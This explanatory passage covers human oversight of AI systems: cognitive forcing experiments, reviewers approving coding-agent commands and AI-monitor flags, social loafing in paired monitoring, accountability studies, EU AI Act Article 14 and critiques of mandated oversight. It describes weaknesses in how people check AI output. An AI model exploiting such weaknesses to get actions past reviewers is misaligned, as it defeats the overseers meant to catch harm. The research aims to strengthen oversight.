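People can't simply copy an AI's answer if they have to commit to their own before seeing it. This kind of requirement is called a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think when they might otherwise take a shortcut. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time.

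In one design, people decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is approximate and is calculated from the other two.

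| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, though people using them still did much worse than unaided people on the questions the AI got wrong. The designs also seem to have slightly reduced people's use of the AI's correct suggestions. This nearly cancelled out the gain, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly. If the AI had been right much more often than 75% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy. The designs could still be worthwhile for oversight, where following a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

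Participants rated the forcing designs more complex than the simpler displays (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more from the forcing designs but also liked them less. A company that chose its review screen by user preference might therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

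The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs, so the results don't show that judging first helped. The mammogram experiments support judging first more specifically, since people who searched each image before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers. A newer experiment shows that forcing designs can also make people's judgements less accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several of them on people checking the plans and drafts of an AI writing assistant, with errors planted in three of five tasks. With one design, called Assumptions, the odds that people judged the work accurately were less than half the odds with no forcing. If 60% of judgements would otherwise have been accurate, about 40% would be accurate with this design.

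Checking an AI's plan for a piece of writing resembles supervising an agent more than choosing ingredients does, but it is still different from approving commands on a live system. Jarmak warns against assuming that the meal experiment's result holds for software review, and expects that experienced reviewers who have to explain each decision may learn to type meaningless text. Delays also take up reviewers' time. With 200 approval prompts a day, a 30-second wait before each would take 100 minutes.

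A reviewer who sees only flagged actions also can't judge them before learning the monitor's verdict, because they already know that every action in the queue was flagged. The organisation could hide the monitor's explanation until the reviewer has answered. To hide the verdict too, it would have to mix unflagged actions into the queue, and adding one for each flagged action would double the reviewer's work.

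### Adding a second person or making someone accountable

Skitka's experiment with 144 students also tested whether two people catch more than one person does. Half of the crews had only a pilot. In the other half, a pilot steered and pressed the buttons while a co-pilot watched the same screen and did multiplication problems. Both were responsible for watching. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

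On average, crews missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people had each missed 31% independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. Some events are harder for everyone, which would reduce the benefit of a second person, but the crews showed no benefit at all. This suggests that partners watched less carefully than they would have alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone.

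Two people sharing a screen provide a weak second check. A second person reviewing an AI agent should reach a separate conclusion, as each radiologist does in Swedish double reading, preferably without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Even then, both may make the same mistake if they read the same explanation from the same AI monitor.

Making people answer for the result might prevent loafing, but experiments have had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed similar accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to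 begin with. Pilots are also used to answering for their decisions, so another demand may add little to the accountability they already feel.

Alertness also depends on what people are accountable for. A developer whose manager counts finished features has a reason to approve the agent's next command, even if the company says safety comes first. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the overseer should not benefit when the AI's output is approved, and that organisations should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Neither is easy to arrange with coding agents, because the person approving the command is usually the one who wants the work done.

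### What a legal duty to oversee can achieve

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these remedies into law. Companies that build high-risk AI systems must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date these rules would begin to apply to most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

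The rule about two people is sensibly worded, because it requires separate checks. The rule about awareness has less evidence behind it. Skitka's explanation of the two errors was very close to what Article 14 asks for. Students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directions and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. In the mammogram experiments, simply telling people about the software's drawbacks made no difference. A company could meet the requirement with a good training course and a clear display, and still have overseers who catch few errors.

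Green (2022) thinks rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies give governments a reason to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair to use. If someone is harmed, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the person who was supposed to be watching. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

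An experiment by the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre supports the first part of this argument. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Those advised by an AI that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI led to less gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that the professionals needed guidance on when to overrule the AI.

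These professionals may not have been inattentive. Discrimination is hard to see in a single decision, because a rejected applicant might have been rejected anyway. It becomes obvious only when someone compares many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore propose several layers of oversight, in which one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, while others look for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned.

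Their framework also offers a partial reply to Green. They define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an organisation can test whether its oversight works. A bank could give its loan officers past applications with known errors in the AI's recommendations, then count how many errors they corrected and how many good recommendations they wrongly changed. To test for unfair treatment, it could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same. They warn that managers could use such records to monitor staff for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

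Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so the disagreement is mostly about what should happen when that evidence is missing. If an organisation can record a poor result, retrain its reviewers and keep using the system, testing gives the system undeserved credibility, just as an untested human reviewer does. Testing protects people only if a bad enough result forces the organisation to change the system or stop using it.
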